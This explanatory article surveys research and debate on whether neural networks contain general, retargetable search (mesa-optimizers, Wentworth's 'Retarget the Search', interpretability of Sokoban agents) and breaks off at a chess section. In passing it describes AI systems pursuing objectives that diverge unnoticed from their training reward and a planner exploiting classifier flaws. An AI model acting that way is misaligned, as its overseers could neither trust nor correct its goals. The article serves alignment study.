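# Do neural networks plan with shared, retargetable machinery?

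## What it means for a network to plan, to share machinery and to be retargetable

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, which a training process tunes until the outputs score well. Nobody writes the procedures the finished network uses. Its developers know the training data and the score, but they have to find out how the network gets from a question to an answer by studying its internals after training. Many networks now do work that a person would have to plan, such as writing long programs or playing chess, and researchers disagree about how the networks do it. Some expect a capable network to contain one general planning process that serves every subject, while others expect many narrow tricks that may share a few parts.

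Much of the interest in this question comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. If a network has one planner, its goal may be stored in one place, and some alignment researchers have proposed finding and replacing it. The same design would also let the network use all its abilities to pursue a bad goal. Neither point applies in any simple way to a network that relies on a collection of separate heuristics, or "bag of tricks".

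A navigation program that gives good directions in two hundred cities may contain a single route-finder that can work out a path to any destination on any street map. Or it may contain memorised routes for the trips people usually ask about in each city. For those trips, both versions give the same directions until the roads change. If a bridge closes, the route-finder can use the updated map to find a way over the next bridge, but the memorised route still leads to the closed one.

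### What counts as search

The route-finder uses search, a process that considers possible actions or plans and selects among them by how well they reach a target. The target is the goal of the search, as the system represents it internally. A heuristic, such as "take the ring road after seven", is a shortcut that gives a good action or estimate without searching, often in only one domain.

In an influential definition along these lines, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches a space of outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Behaviour alone can't show whether a system meets this definition. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm, and the searching was done by the person who designed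 it. Similarly, a program that follows a memorised route only replays the result of a search done when the route was first worked out.

Beyond clear cases like these, researchers disagree about what counts as search. On a narrow reading, search means listing candidate actions and evaluating the consequences of each. But people rarely solve hard problems that way. Someone crossing an unfamiliar city with a river asks which bridges are open, picks one, and only then thinks about streets, spending most of the effort on constraints and subproblems and very little on comparing complete routes. An experimenter who looked inside such a planner for a list of candidate routes would find none and might wrongly conclude that it does not search. A very loose reading would include an image classifier, because it narrows a huge range of possibilities down to one answer, but hardly anyone wants to call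 that planning. Researchers also haven't settled whether search is the right thing to look for. Hubinger and colleagues assume that systems that search have coherent objectives, but they concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having them.

Search can also use heuristics. A standard route-finding algorithm uses straight-line distance to guess which streets are worth exploring, and this heuristic works for any destination in any city. So finding heuristics in a network does not show that it lacks a general planner.

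### Three claims that come apart

Discussions of general search often run together three claims:

1. *Planning.* The network uses a representation of a later outcome to choose the steps that lead there.
2. *Sharing.* The same internal parts do this in unrelated domains.
3. *Retargetability.* Changing only the internal representation of the target makes the network pursue the new target competently.

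A system can plan without sharing machinery across tasks. A company could write a separate route-finder for each city. Each one would really search for routes and could find a way around a closed bridge, but deleting Lisbon's would not stop Osaka's from working.

Sharing does not bring retargetability either. Imagine one route-finder for all two hundred cities, built for ambulances, in which every step of the calculation ranks streets by their distance to the nearest hospital. It plans and it works everywhere, yet it has no slot into which anyone could write "railway station". To change the destination, the engineers would have to rebuild it. (The reverse can happen too: Lisbon's separate program may accept any destination at all, which makes it retargetable in Lisbon and nowhere else.)

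Because of the word "only" in the third claim, the experimenter has to alter the stored destination while leaving the request unchanged. Typing a new destination doesn't test the claim, since a new request changes everything that follows from it, and any chatbot behaves differently when given different requests.

A successful swap does not prove that a network searches for a route. A program that holds a memorised route between every pair of addresses in town would also give correct directions after someone overwrote the destination, without any search. A better test would both swap the destination and close a bridge on the memorised route to it, because the program would still send people over that bridge.

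### Between one planner and none

The two versions of the navigation program are extremes, and a real network could fall at several points between them. In the table, cities stand for domains such as chess, arithmetic or poetry.

| Possible finding | What the cities have in common | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts | Ideas such as "bridge" and "one-way street"; the directions come from separate machinery | The same internal representations appear, and have effects, in many domains |
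| Shared subroutines | A routine for, say, comparing two distances, used by otherwise separate programs | Disabling one part spoils the same small step in several domains |
| Shared planner with local heuristics | One route-finder, plus rules of thumb for each city | One mechanism selects among options everywhere, drawing on parts that matter in a single domain |
| Fully general search | One process that also handles timetables and chess, and needs no new parts for a new problem | The same mechanism reaches new targets in unfamiliar domains |

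Evidence for one row gives little support to the rows below it. For example, two navigation apps can use the same street map but share no route-finding code.

### How a transformer passes information along

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes that list through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any point is the sum of the token's original list and the outputs of all earlier layers. The layers pass information to one another through the stream, which does no processing itself. It is some hundreds of numbers wide in small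 models and tens of thousands in large ones.

The network processes information with two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens by copying it from one token's stream into another's, usually through a narrow slice of 64 or 128 dimensions. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the information at each token separately, using simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score for every possible next token, outputs one token, and runs all the layers again to produce the following one.

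All text goes through the same layers of a transformer, so all domains share everything at that level, and the claim that they share machinery is interesting only for much smaller parts of the network. In a standard transformer, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones during a single pass. A network that needs the same operation early and late in one pass can't send a result back to a lower layer, so it must have learned the operation in two places. A transformer might therefore use one method in all domains and still hold several copies of it.

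### Features, circuits and the tools that expose them

Most single neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers instead study features, which are directions or units in the network's activity that each stand for one recognisable thing, such as Texas or the end of a line of verse. The concept is useful, but Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with authors from many of the field's research groups, that no one has yet found a satisfying formal definition. A circuit is a set of connected features, attention heads or neurons that together produce a behaviour.

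Researchers can find features by training a transcoder, a second network that imitates an MLP layer but has many more units, nearly all of them at zero on any given input. The transcoder takes the layer's input $h$, computes $z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$, and estimates the layer's output as $W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$ (notation from Hanna and Ameisen, 2026, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*). Each entry of $z$ is a feature. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and checking which words it makes more likely. Dunefsky (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed how to trace circuits through transcoders trained on models of up to 1.4 billion weights.

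*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea in an attribution graph, a diagram of the model's computation on a single prompt. The nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the candidate outputs and error terms for what the transcoder failed to reproduce. Each arrow gives the direct contribution of one node to another, which is the source's activity times the strength of the connection. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and losing 20% of the behaviour it explains.

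These graphs describe the stand-in, which is an imperfect copy of the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues ran an 18-layer model with features in place of its MLPs, its top choice for the next token matched the original's on about half of their test prompts. The graphs themselves include error terms, which restore the exact output without explaining it. The method also held attention fixed, so a graph showed what information moved between tokens but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to cover attention.

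Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found that many features are close copies of single neurons. These copies account for around half or more of feature activity in the later layers of most of the models. The other features varied more from one training run of the transcoder to the next and matched the MLP's own computation less well. If a claim of sharing rests on "the same feature" appearing in two domains, a second transcoder might not have a single feature that covers both.

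### Why intervention is needed

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some piece of information from a network's activity. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes can succeed on activity with no causal connection to the output. This can easily mislead researchers who are looking for planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its outputs many steps ahead, even though the model doesn't plan. For planning, they therefore require that the representation of a later word *cause* that word and also shape the words leading up to it.

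To establish causes, researchers change the activity and watch the output. They have three common ways of doing it:

- Ablation deletes a component's activity, for instance by setting it to zero.
- Activation patching copies activity from one run into another.
- Steering adds to internal activity, or scales it, to push behaviour in a chosen direction.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain patching with a pair of prompts. An experimenter runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activity, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's activity with the saved version, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift suggests that the component handles the landmark, whereas an ablation might break the answer by damaging the model's general ability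 to process English. Copying activity from a working run into a broken one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary.

The closest published parallel to the navigation program is an experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. The attribution graph showed two paths to that answer, one through "Texas" features and the other a memorised shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento.

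That is good evidence of a real intermediate step, and of a circuit that accepts a different value in the same slot. It is not yet retargeting, because the swap changed an intermediate fact but left the task of naming a capital the same. Some swaps also needed a stronger intervention, all of them cases where the substitute was not a US state. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, so their published cases are the successes.

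*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains what each kind of evidence can show, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. A probe can show that refusal is readable from a layer. An intervention can show that changing the layer changes refusal on the prompts tested, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will be the same on new prompts. Similarly, a claim that a network plans across domains needs to be tested in more than one domain.

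Ablation can wrongly suggest that a network has a shared planner, and it can also miss parts that are shared. Removing something every text depends on, such as the handling of grammar, hurts both chess commentary and poetry even if they share no planner. Removing a part that is shared may do little visible damage, because some networks have backup heads that take over when the usual ones fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the loss.

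An effect measured by patching one component at a time might also change once something upstream changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove that in idealised networks such single patches cannot detect certain interactions between components, and that more goes undetected as the number of components grows. They also tested the effect of upstream changes in a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The circuit picks the right name to finish a sentence like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Changing one attention head altered the effect of a later head by a median of 2.62% of its typical size, so on that circuit the single-patch measurements still held after an upstream change.

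## The theoretical case for and against a general search with a replaceable goal

The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out a plan for replacing a network's goal from inside in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". The plan has three steps:

1. Find the network's internal concept of whatever its developers want it to aim for, such as what the user intends.
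2. Find the internal search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that this concept becomes its target.

Wentworth makes two assumptions. The first is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that very different minds learning about the same world end up with many of the same concepts. If it holds, the network will have a usable concept of the desired target. The second is that training produces a general-purpose, retargetable search process. This means assuming that the network plans and that its planning machinery is both shared and retargetable.

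If either assumption fails, Wentworth expects many rival alignment schemes to work less well too, since a network without recognisable concepts would be hard to interpret for any purpose. He adds that such a system might not be very dangerous anyway, if dangerous intelligence requires retargetable search. That condition is doubtful, because a network with separate planning machinery for each domain could still be very capable in most of them, and it would have no single target to overwrite.

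He doesn't think the plan is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also expects that developers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, starting when it is partly formed. They would probably have to build the target from the network's own concepts, because a ready-made one may not exist.

That last job has turned out to be a large part of the work. In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth considers doing it with ROME, a method that edits a fact in a language model (so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for instance) by slightly changing its weights. He thinks such edits are too unreliable, because the parts of the network that researchers choose to edit usually handle several concepts at once. Retargeting was still the last step in *The Plan* (2025), but nearly all the research it describes is about abstraction. One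 commenter there doubted that an AI would have natural concepts of things like love and humour, which may depend on how human minds are built.

### Why training might produce a search process

Wentworth took his second assumption from Hubinger and colleagues, who start from the fact that training searches through possible weight settings for a network that scores well. They call the training procedure the base optimizer. If the network it finds also runs a search, they call that network a mesa-optimizer and its internal target the mesa-objective. Programmers write the training objective but not the mesa-objective.

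The objective an agent learns to pursue, called its mesa-objective, can differ from the one it was trained on without anyone noticing. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to search for doors or for red things, and either search will earn full reward until the agent meets a blue door. Hubinger and colleagues call matching the two objectives the inner alignment problem. Wentworth argues that retargeting removes this problem completely, because it would set the mesa-objective directly. It leaves the outer alignment problem, which is to choose an objective that captures what people want.

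Their main reason to expect search is that training environments vary. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit cuts the remaining options in half. Imagine that training has $P$ bits to spend on an environment with $N$ kinds of situation, each of which calls for entirely different behaviour. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on building a network that does $x$ bits of search whenever it runs, and spread the rest over the $N$ situations as ready-made behaviour. Each situation then benefits from

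$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits in total, and the model assumes that training settles on the $x$ that makes this largest. The second term isn't divided by $N$ because the network only has to search in the situation it is actually facing.

For example, take a budget of $P=100$ and suppose that search uses $f(x)=x^2$ of it. With two situations, the best choice is $x=1$, which raises the total from 50 bits to only 50.5. With ten, it is $x=5$, which raises the total from 10 to 12.5. With twenty, it is $x=10$, which uses the whole budget on search and doubles the total from 5 to 10.

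Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its conclusion depends heavily on the simplification that every situation needs entirely different behaviour. Under that assumption, no rule of thumb can help in more than one situation. In real environments, many rules help in many situations, and a network can learn such a rule once and use it wherever it applies, as it can with search.

Another argument for general search is based on compression. A list of turns through a very large maze is long, while a program that can solve any maze is fairly short. A training procedure that favours short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if it used only one maze.

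They acknowledge that other pressures work against search. A penalty on running time favours answers worked out in advance. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network through many small changes, so it may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of it is in place. But being able to save intermediate results helps search, because it gives the network longer to compute. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering can do this.

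Even if all of this favours search, a mesa-optimizer could still have one fixed objective, like the route-finder built only for ambulances.

### Recursion and relaxation

Wentworth (johnswentworth) gave his reasons for expecting retargetability in a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or does well on the goal. The definition doesn't specify how the process finds the plan or require it to handle every possible problem.

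His main new argument is that search is recursive. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finder looks for ways to get to Sacramento or San Francisco, and each of those is another route-finding problem. It can solve them with the same method only if that method accepts other destinations. So a network could benefit from a replaceable target even if its training rewarded only one final goal. *Searching for Search* (2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture, makes the same point.

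In a comment on the follow-up, Thane Ruthenis added that agents often face problems whose answers they can't have memorised. Where failure is fatal, this creates direct pressure towards general problem-solving, on top of any preference for short programs. Wentworth agreed that he had missed this. He also thinks a network that suddenly learned general search could become more capable very quickly, which bears on whether agency arrives at a threshold.

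A general search still has to be fast, which normally requires heuristics, and heuristics tend to be specialised. Wentworth argues that general methods can produce them. The best understood is relaxation, in which the planner ignores most of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the solution to guide its search on the full problem. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store might first look only for a free slot in their calendar, then consider which shop is nearby and whether the frozen food will melt.

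The heuristics this produces depend on the environment much more than on the goal. For a busy person, "find a free slot first" is a good way to start planning a shopping trip, a workout or a holiday. A planner that relied on such heuristics could change its goal and keep most of them.

### Moving the goal on a small grid

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah was not convinced. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he objected that anyone who retargeted an AI running a search like A* would have to replace its heuristics as well as its goal. A* is the standard route-finding algorithm. It keeps a list of places it could explore next and always picks the one with the lowest value of

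$$f=g+h,$$

where $g$ is the number of steps taken to get there and $h$ is a heuristic estimate of the steps remaining. Shah thinks good heuristics are very specific to a goal, and would have to become even more so in a powerful system. Wentworth replied that relaxation generates them automatically.

A small example shows what each of them means. The search starts in the centre of a grid with three rows and five columns, and each move goes one square north, south, east or west. The goal is at the east end of the middle row. A wall fills the square between the start and the goal, so the shortest route goes around it in four moves.

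One heuristic is the straight-line distance to the goal, which comes from relaxing the problem by ignoring walls. Another is a table of the exact number of moves from every square to the goal, which a network might learn from long practice. If the goal moves to the west end of the same row, two unobstructed steps from the start, the straight-line distance can be recalculated using only the goal's new location, but the table still holds distances to the old goal.

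| | Old goal, straight line | Old goal, learned table | New goal, straight line | New goal, old table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ for the square west of the start | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| $f$ for the square north of the start | 1 + 2.24 = 3.24 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 2.24 = 3.24 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Squares explored before reaching the goal | 6 | 4 | 2 | 13 |

(The counts include the starting square. When two squares tie, the search picks the one that took more steps to reach.)

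With the old table, the search goes around the wall, passes through the old goal, and explores all thirteen other open squares before it reaches a goal two steps from where it began. It still finds the shortest route on this grid, but with a limit of six squares it would have found no route. On other maps, a heuristic that overestimates the remaining distance can make A* return a longer route than necessary.

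But the table was the better heuristic for the old goal, because the search explored four squares with it instead of six. On a big map full of walls, the difference could be much larger. Shah worries that a training process that scored only the old goal would therefore favor the table. Wentworth's reply depends on the network having to reach many different goals, or many different subgoals on the way to one goal.

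### Whether search is worth its cost

More fundamentally, Shah gives a low prior probability to the claim that intelligence works through a general search process with a replaceable goal, because the claim is very specific. He thinks researchers know too little about the structure of intelligence for the arguments in favour of the claim to raise that probability much. Wentworth agreed that this was one of the points their disagreement depended on. His follow-up is in effect a reply, which tries to show that ordinary pressures, such as a preference for compact programs, would lead to this structure.

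Another objection is that search can require too much computation. A model with only $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans, and Shah expects training to select strongly for efficiency. Wentworth answered that this objection applies to brute-force search, in which a program lists complete plans and checks each one, but not to methods like A*.

Ivan Vendrov made a more detailed version of the argument that search uses too much computation in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). Human programmers like short programs because they want to save their own time, and the shortest program for a hard problem often involves a search. In deep learning, the developers fix the amount of computation in advance, and training selects for weights that make the best use of it. Computation used for search can't be used to run a better ready-made policy. Vendrov therefore thought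 that training might well produce a diffuse bundle of heuristics. He made an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes.

This dispute was partly about the meaning of "search". Vendrov used the narrow reading, while Wentworth used a broader one that includes planning with abstractions and analogies. Vendrov's argument is a reason to doubt that networks list and score thousands of plans, but it may not rule out a more efficient general planner.

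Vendrov commented that Wentworth's follow-up had made him substantially more inclined to expect something like A* inside networks, despite the computational overhead, because of its argument about relaxation. He still rejected the compression argument, because he thought gradient descent favours networks with small weights, which need not have short descriptions. Lucius Bushnaq replied that he had some mathematics suggesting that having small weights and having a short description might be nearly equivalent.

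Vendrov also pointed out that the recursion argument for search is much stronger for recurrent networks. A transformer needs a separate copy of a routine for each stage of a forward pass that uses it, and *Searching for Search* notes that this makes a search algorithm much longer to describe. This weakens both the compression argument and the recursion argument. The objection is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, because they run the same weights again for every new token, with access to the earlier results.

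### Where the plans come from

Shah finds it plausible that a network does a small amount of search, considering ten plans, or even a million, and picking the best. The result would then depend mostly on which plans the network comes up with, so changing the rule that picks among them may not help much.

Hubinger and colleagues measure selection in bits. Picking the best of ten plans contributes about 3 bits, and picking the best of a million contributes about 20. If only one possible plan in $10^{100}$ were good enough, finding one would take about 332 bits. If the final step chose among a million plans, the process that proposes them would have to supply the other 312 bits, and replacing the target of the final selection would not change that process.

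In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope illustrate the problem with an imaginary hospital system. A language model proposes plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Its internal objective is to avoid lawsuits, but its behaviour depends heavily on what the language model tends to propose. If it considered vastly more plans, it would start to find ones that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. Belrose and Pope don't expect the system to come up with cunning schemes for avoiding lawsuits.

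In their hospital system, the generator proposes plans without any information about the target. In the search Wentworth describes, the target shapes the subgoals, and the subgoals shape which plans are proposed, so a new target would change the proposals as well as the final choice. An experimenter could tell the two designs apart by replacing the target and checking whether the network generates different plans or only ranks the same ones differently.

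### The chess engine

Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, thought the trouble with heuristics would make retargeting fail in practice. He took the chess engine Stockfish as his example. Its search could in principle serve any goal, but it gets its speed from heuristics that estimate whether a move leads to a win. It can also use tables of endgame positions computed in advance. If someone changed its goal to a certain number of pawns, those heuristics would be no help and the tables would need computing again. (Xu's own version was to maximise the most pawns the player ever has. Taken literally, this goal is met before the first move, but finishing with as many pawns as possible would make the same point.)

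Xu expects that finding equally good heuristics for the new goal would take a separate learning process. He also thinks good heuristics multiply a system's speed, so that general algorithms can't compete. He compares sorting a list by random shuffling with quicksort, a standard sorting method. For ten items, shuffling until they are in order takes an average of 3,628,800 tries, while quicksort takes about 24 comparisons.

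Quicksort is an awkward example for his case, though. It is highly specialised for sorting, but within sorting it is completely retargetable. It can sort a list by price, date or name if the programmer gives it a different rule for comparing two items, because it exploits structure that every sorting problem shares. Wentworth's environment-specific heuristics work in the same way. Stockfish's heuristics exploit structure specific to winning, and much less of that would carry over to a goal about pawns. How well a network can be retargeted may depend on which kind of heuristic it mostly relies on, and we can't tell from either example which kind networks in general rely on.

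Wentworth accepted that specialised heuristics make systems much faster at most tasks, but replied that systems specialised to that degree would not be the generally capable ones that pose most of the risk. Xu answered that general systems are also better at pursuing some goals than others. People, for example, can pursue all sorts of goals but are much better at seeking status than at building large cubes of iron. An AI retargeted to human values might likewise be able to pursue them, but only badly. If it had to compete with AIs that had not been retargeted, Xu thought it could be as far behind them as older methods are behind modern deep learning.

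Another commenter expected less competition, because researchers with tools good enough to retarget one AI could probably retarget all the relevant ones. Inefficient pursuit of the right goal might then be enough. To avoid this inefficiency, someone else suggested using such tools to read off the search's target early in training and, if it was wrong, starting again with a modified training process. The network would then develop its heuristics for the right goal from the beginning.

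### A goal slot is not enough

Belrose and Pope object to the idea of a "goal slot" attached to a separate engine that will pursue whatever goal the slot contains. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that this flexibility is inefficient because the system has to keep information that is useless for its current goal in case it is useful for another, and has to give up shortcuts that serve only one goal.

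In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge argues that even if it is possible to build an AI for any goal, a particular AI may be unable to switch goals while it runs. Planning from scratch at every step would allow such switching but takes a lot of computation. Developers therefore often use agents that learn policies or estimates of value instead, an approach that *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls amortised optimisation. Millidge warns that a policy learned for one reward may perform very badly under another.

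This can happen even when the agent has a perfectly clear goal slot. Successor features, a technique from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), provide one on purpose. The reward for each step is $\phi\cdot w$, where $\phi$ lists what the step yields and $w$ is how much each item is worth. For each available action, the agent learns $\psi$, the total of $\phi$ it can expect if it takes that action and then follows its usual policy. The value of the action is

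$$Q=\psi\cdot w.$$

To change the goal, an experimenter overwrites $w$, and one multiplication gives the new values.

Suppose an agent that has learned to collect gold is standing at a junction. A chest on the left holds 3 gold and 4 silver. A room on the right has two chests, one holding 5 gold and the other 10 silver, and the agent may open only one of them. It has always taken the gold in that room. The experimenter then changes its goal from $w=(1,0)$, which counts only gold, to $w=(0,1)$, which counts only silver.

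| Choice at the junction | Learned $\psi$ (gold, silver) | $Q$ for gold | $Q$ for silver | Most silver available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Right | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The agent now goes left and collects 4 silver, although it could have collected 10. The multiplication correctly gave the silver the agent would get on the right if it kept behaving as it did when its goal was gold. Learning $\psi$ again under the new goal would give (0, 10) for the right-hand choice and fix the mistake, but that takes more training or planning. An agent that had also kept a $\psi$ from earlier practice with silver could compare the two and go right.

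An experimenter could easily count this as a successful swap, since the agent changed direction and its silver went from 0 to 4. They would see the failure only if they knew that 10 was available. Experiments that try to change the goals of small trained agents also need to compare what the agent got with what it could have gotten.

The strength of the efficiency argument depends on what the network was trained to do. An agent with one lifelong goal gains little from being able to replace it, apart from the benefits of recursion. A language model gets a different task in almost every prompt, so flexibility is useful during training. But the model could learn to respond well to a huge range of prompts without storing its goal in one place where it could be overwritten.

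### Retargeting a person, and which call to change

Shah expected that researchers could not easily retarget an adult human, even if they could read and edit the person's brain. Wentworth thought that they basically could, and described a colleague whose job had included finding housing for thirteen people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and moderating online debates. Something in the colleague's head could evidently plan for all of these. Wentworth conceded that most people act from habit most of the time, and that someone whose search was fixed on a single target would therefore be very unlike a normal human.

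The example is good evidence that people are flexible, but it doesn't show that a surgeon could find one place in the brain that stores the goal "ship the books" and replace it with another goal. A request to ship books is an input, like a new destination typed into a navigation program. The colleague hears it, weighs it against other motives and could refuse.

It also raises the question of what to overwrite. If a person or an AI uses search as a tool, some other part decides what to search for. Shah asked whether Wentworth meant to replace that part with a fixed concept of human values. He also asked why, if an AI could work well after that change, training wouldn't have already put a fixed concept of reward there.

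Wentworth replied that the search needs to keep changing its own target as it works through subproblems, so researchers should replace only the target of the outermost call, the search that starts all the others. Suppose a route-finder is planning a trip to Seattle and is working out a route to Sacramento as a subproblem. Replacing both destinations with Denver would ruin the plan, but replacing only Seattle would produce a route to Denver with whatever intermediate stops make sense.

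In ordinary software, a programmer can see which call started the others. A trained network has no such record, so researchers would need a way to distinguish its final goal from the subgoal it is currently working on. Shah accepted that a learned program could plausibly have this structure, and he saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail if it did. He still expected real systems to be tuned much more closely to their training domains and to rely less on search.

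## Small trained agents: plans found and goals changed

Researchers can check some of these expectations in small networks. An agent with a few million weights that plays a game on a grid is simple enough to analyze in detail, and its developers know exactly what it was rewarded for. Experiments on such agents have produced good evidence of planning. Attempts to change an agent's goal by altering its internals have had more mixed results.

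### Plans in a box-pushing agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to solve. This has made the game a common test of planning.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays on an 8×8 grid with four boxes. It learned by trial and reward, with no simulator of the game and no built-in planning procedure. Its recurrent network, called a DRC, has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move, and each pass is called a "tick". Each layer is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square, so researchers can examine what the agent has stored about each square.

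Other researchers had already found that DRC agents solve more levels when they have extra time to compute. But a collection of learned heuristics might also benefit from extra time, so Bush and colleagues looked for the plans themselves. They guessed that a planner would need two facts about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

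Each fact can take the value up, down, left, right or never. It depends on what the agent does during the rest of the level, so the researchers could record it only afterwards. They then trained probes to predict it in advance from the 32 numbers at that square. Probes trained on the raw board did far worse, so the agent had computed something about its future moves that a simple probe couldn't get from the board alone.

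When the researchers decoded every square at once, the arrows mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets. These routes formed over successive ticks, some growing forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several could grow at the same time. This resembles bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a route until the two paths meet. In some levels, the agent began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one.

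The plans also improved with time. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plan matched what the agent later did increasingly well. They also tried a version of the closed bridge by making walls appear and disappear during a level, and they give examples in which the agent adapted its plan.

To find out whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. For each value, such as "left" or "never", a probe has learned a direction $w$ in the agent's activity. The researchers changed the activity $g$ at a square to

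$$g' = g + w.$$

They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent then solved by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size.

| What the researchers redirected | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| The same, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
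| The route of a box | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| The same, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Changes in the agent during training support the same conclusion. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps. The copies whose plans were easier to read gained more from extra thinking time.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure in another network of the same design without needing probes. They inspected by hand each of the network's 96 channels, which are grids of numbers laid out like the board. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a certain direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%,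 compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still cut it by 41.3%.

The network builds its plan in four stages, which overlap in time:

1. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the agent start short pieces of path beside them.
2. Other filters, the plan extension kernels, lengthen each piece a square or so at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour going straight on over turning.
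3. Obstacles produce negative numbers. The same kernels carry these back along the path and erase it, so that another route can grow in its place.
4. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

For the last stage, the researchers used a level with two equally good routes. Normally, the plan for one route soon suppressed the plan for the other. When the researchers deleted the connections between the two competing channels, both plans stayed active.

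These filters contain part of a model of the game, such as that a push to the right moves a box one square right. The agent learned this from reward alone. It had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level when the researchers made the extension kernels 1.4 times as strong. They found the same kinds of kernel in four other networks trained from different random starting weights.

An earlier paper on this network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), explained why extra time helps. The agent has learned to give itself more time to plan. It often paces for a few steps before it touches a box, and its plan changes faster than usual during those steps.

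Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found a mesa-optimizer, the kind of learned searcher that Hubinger and colleagues had predicted. They add that its values differ slightly from its reward. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step, but the numbers in the path channels don't fall as a route gets longer. The agent still tends to take short routes, because a short path usually connects a box to a target before a long one does. The researchers exploited this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

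The network clearly selects among routes, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires it to represent an objective explicitly, and it's less clear that it does. It has channels that mark where the targets are, but the rule that boxes belong on targets seems to be built into the filters that start paths beside them. That makes the network look like the route-finder built only for ambulances.

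### Looking ahead in chess

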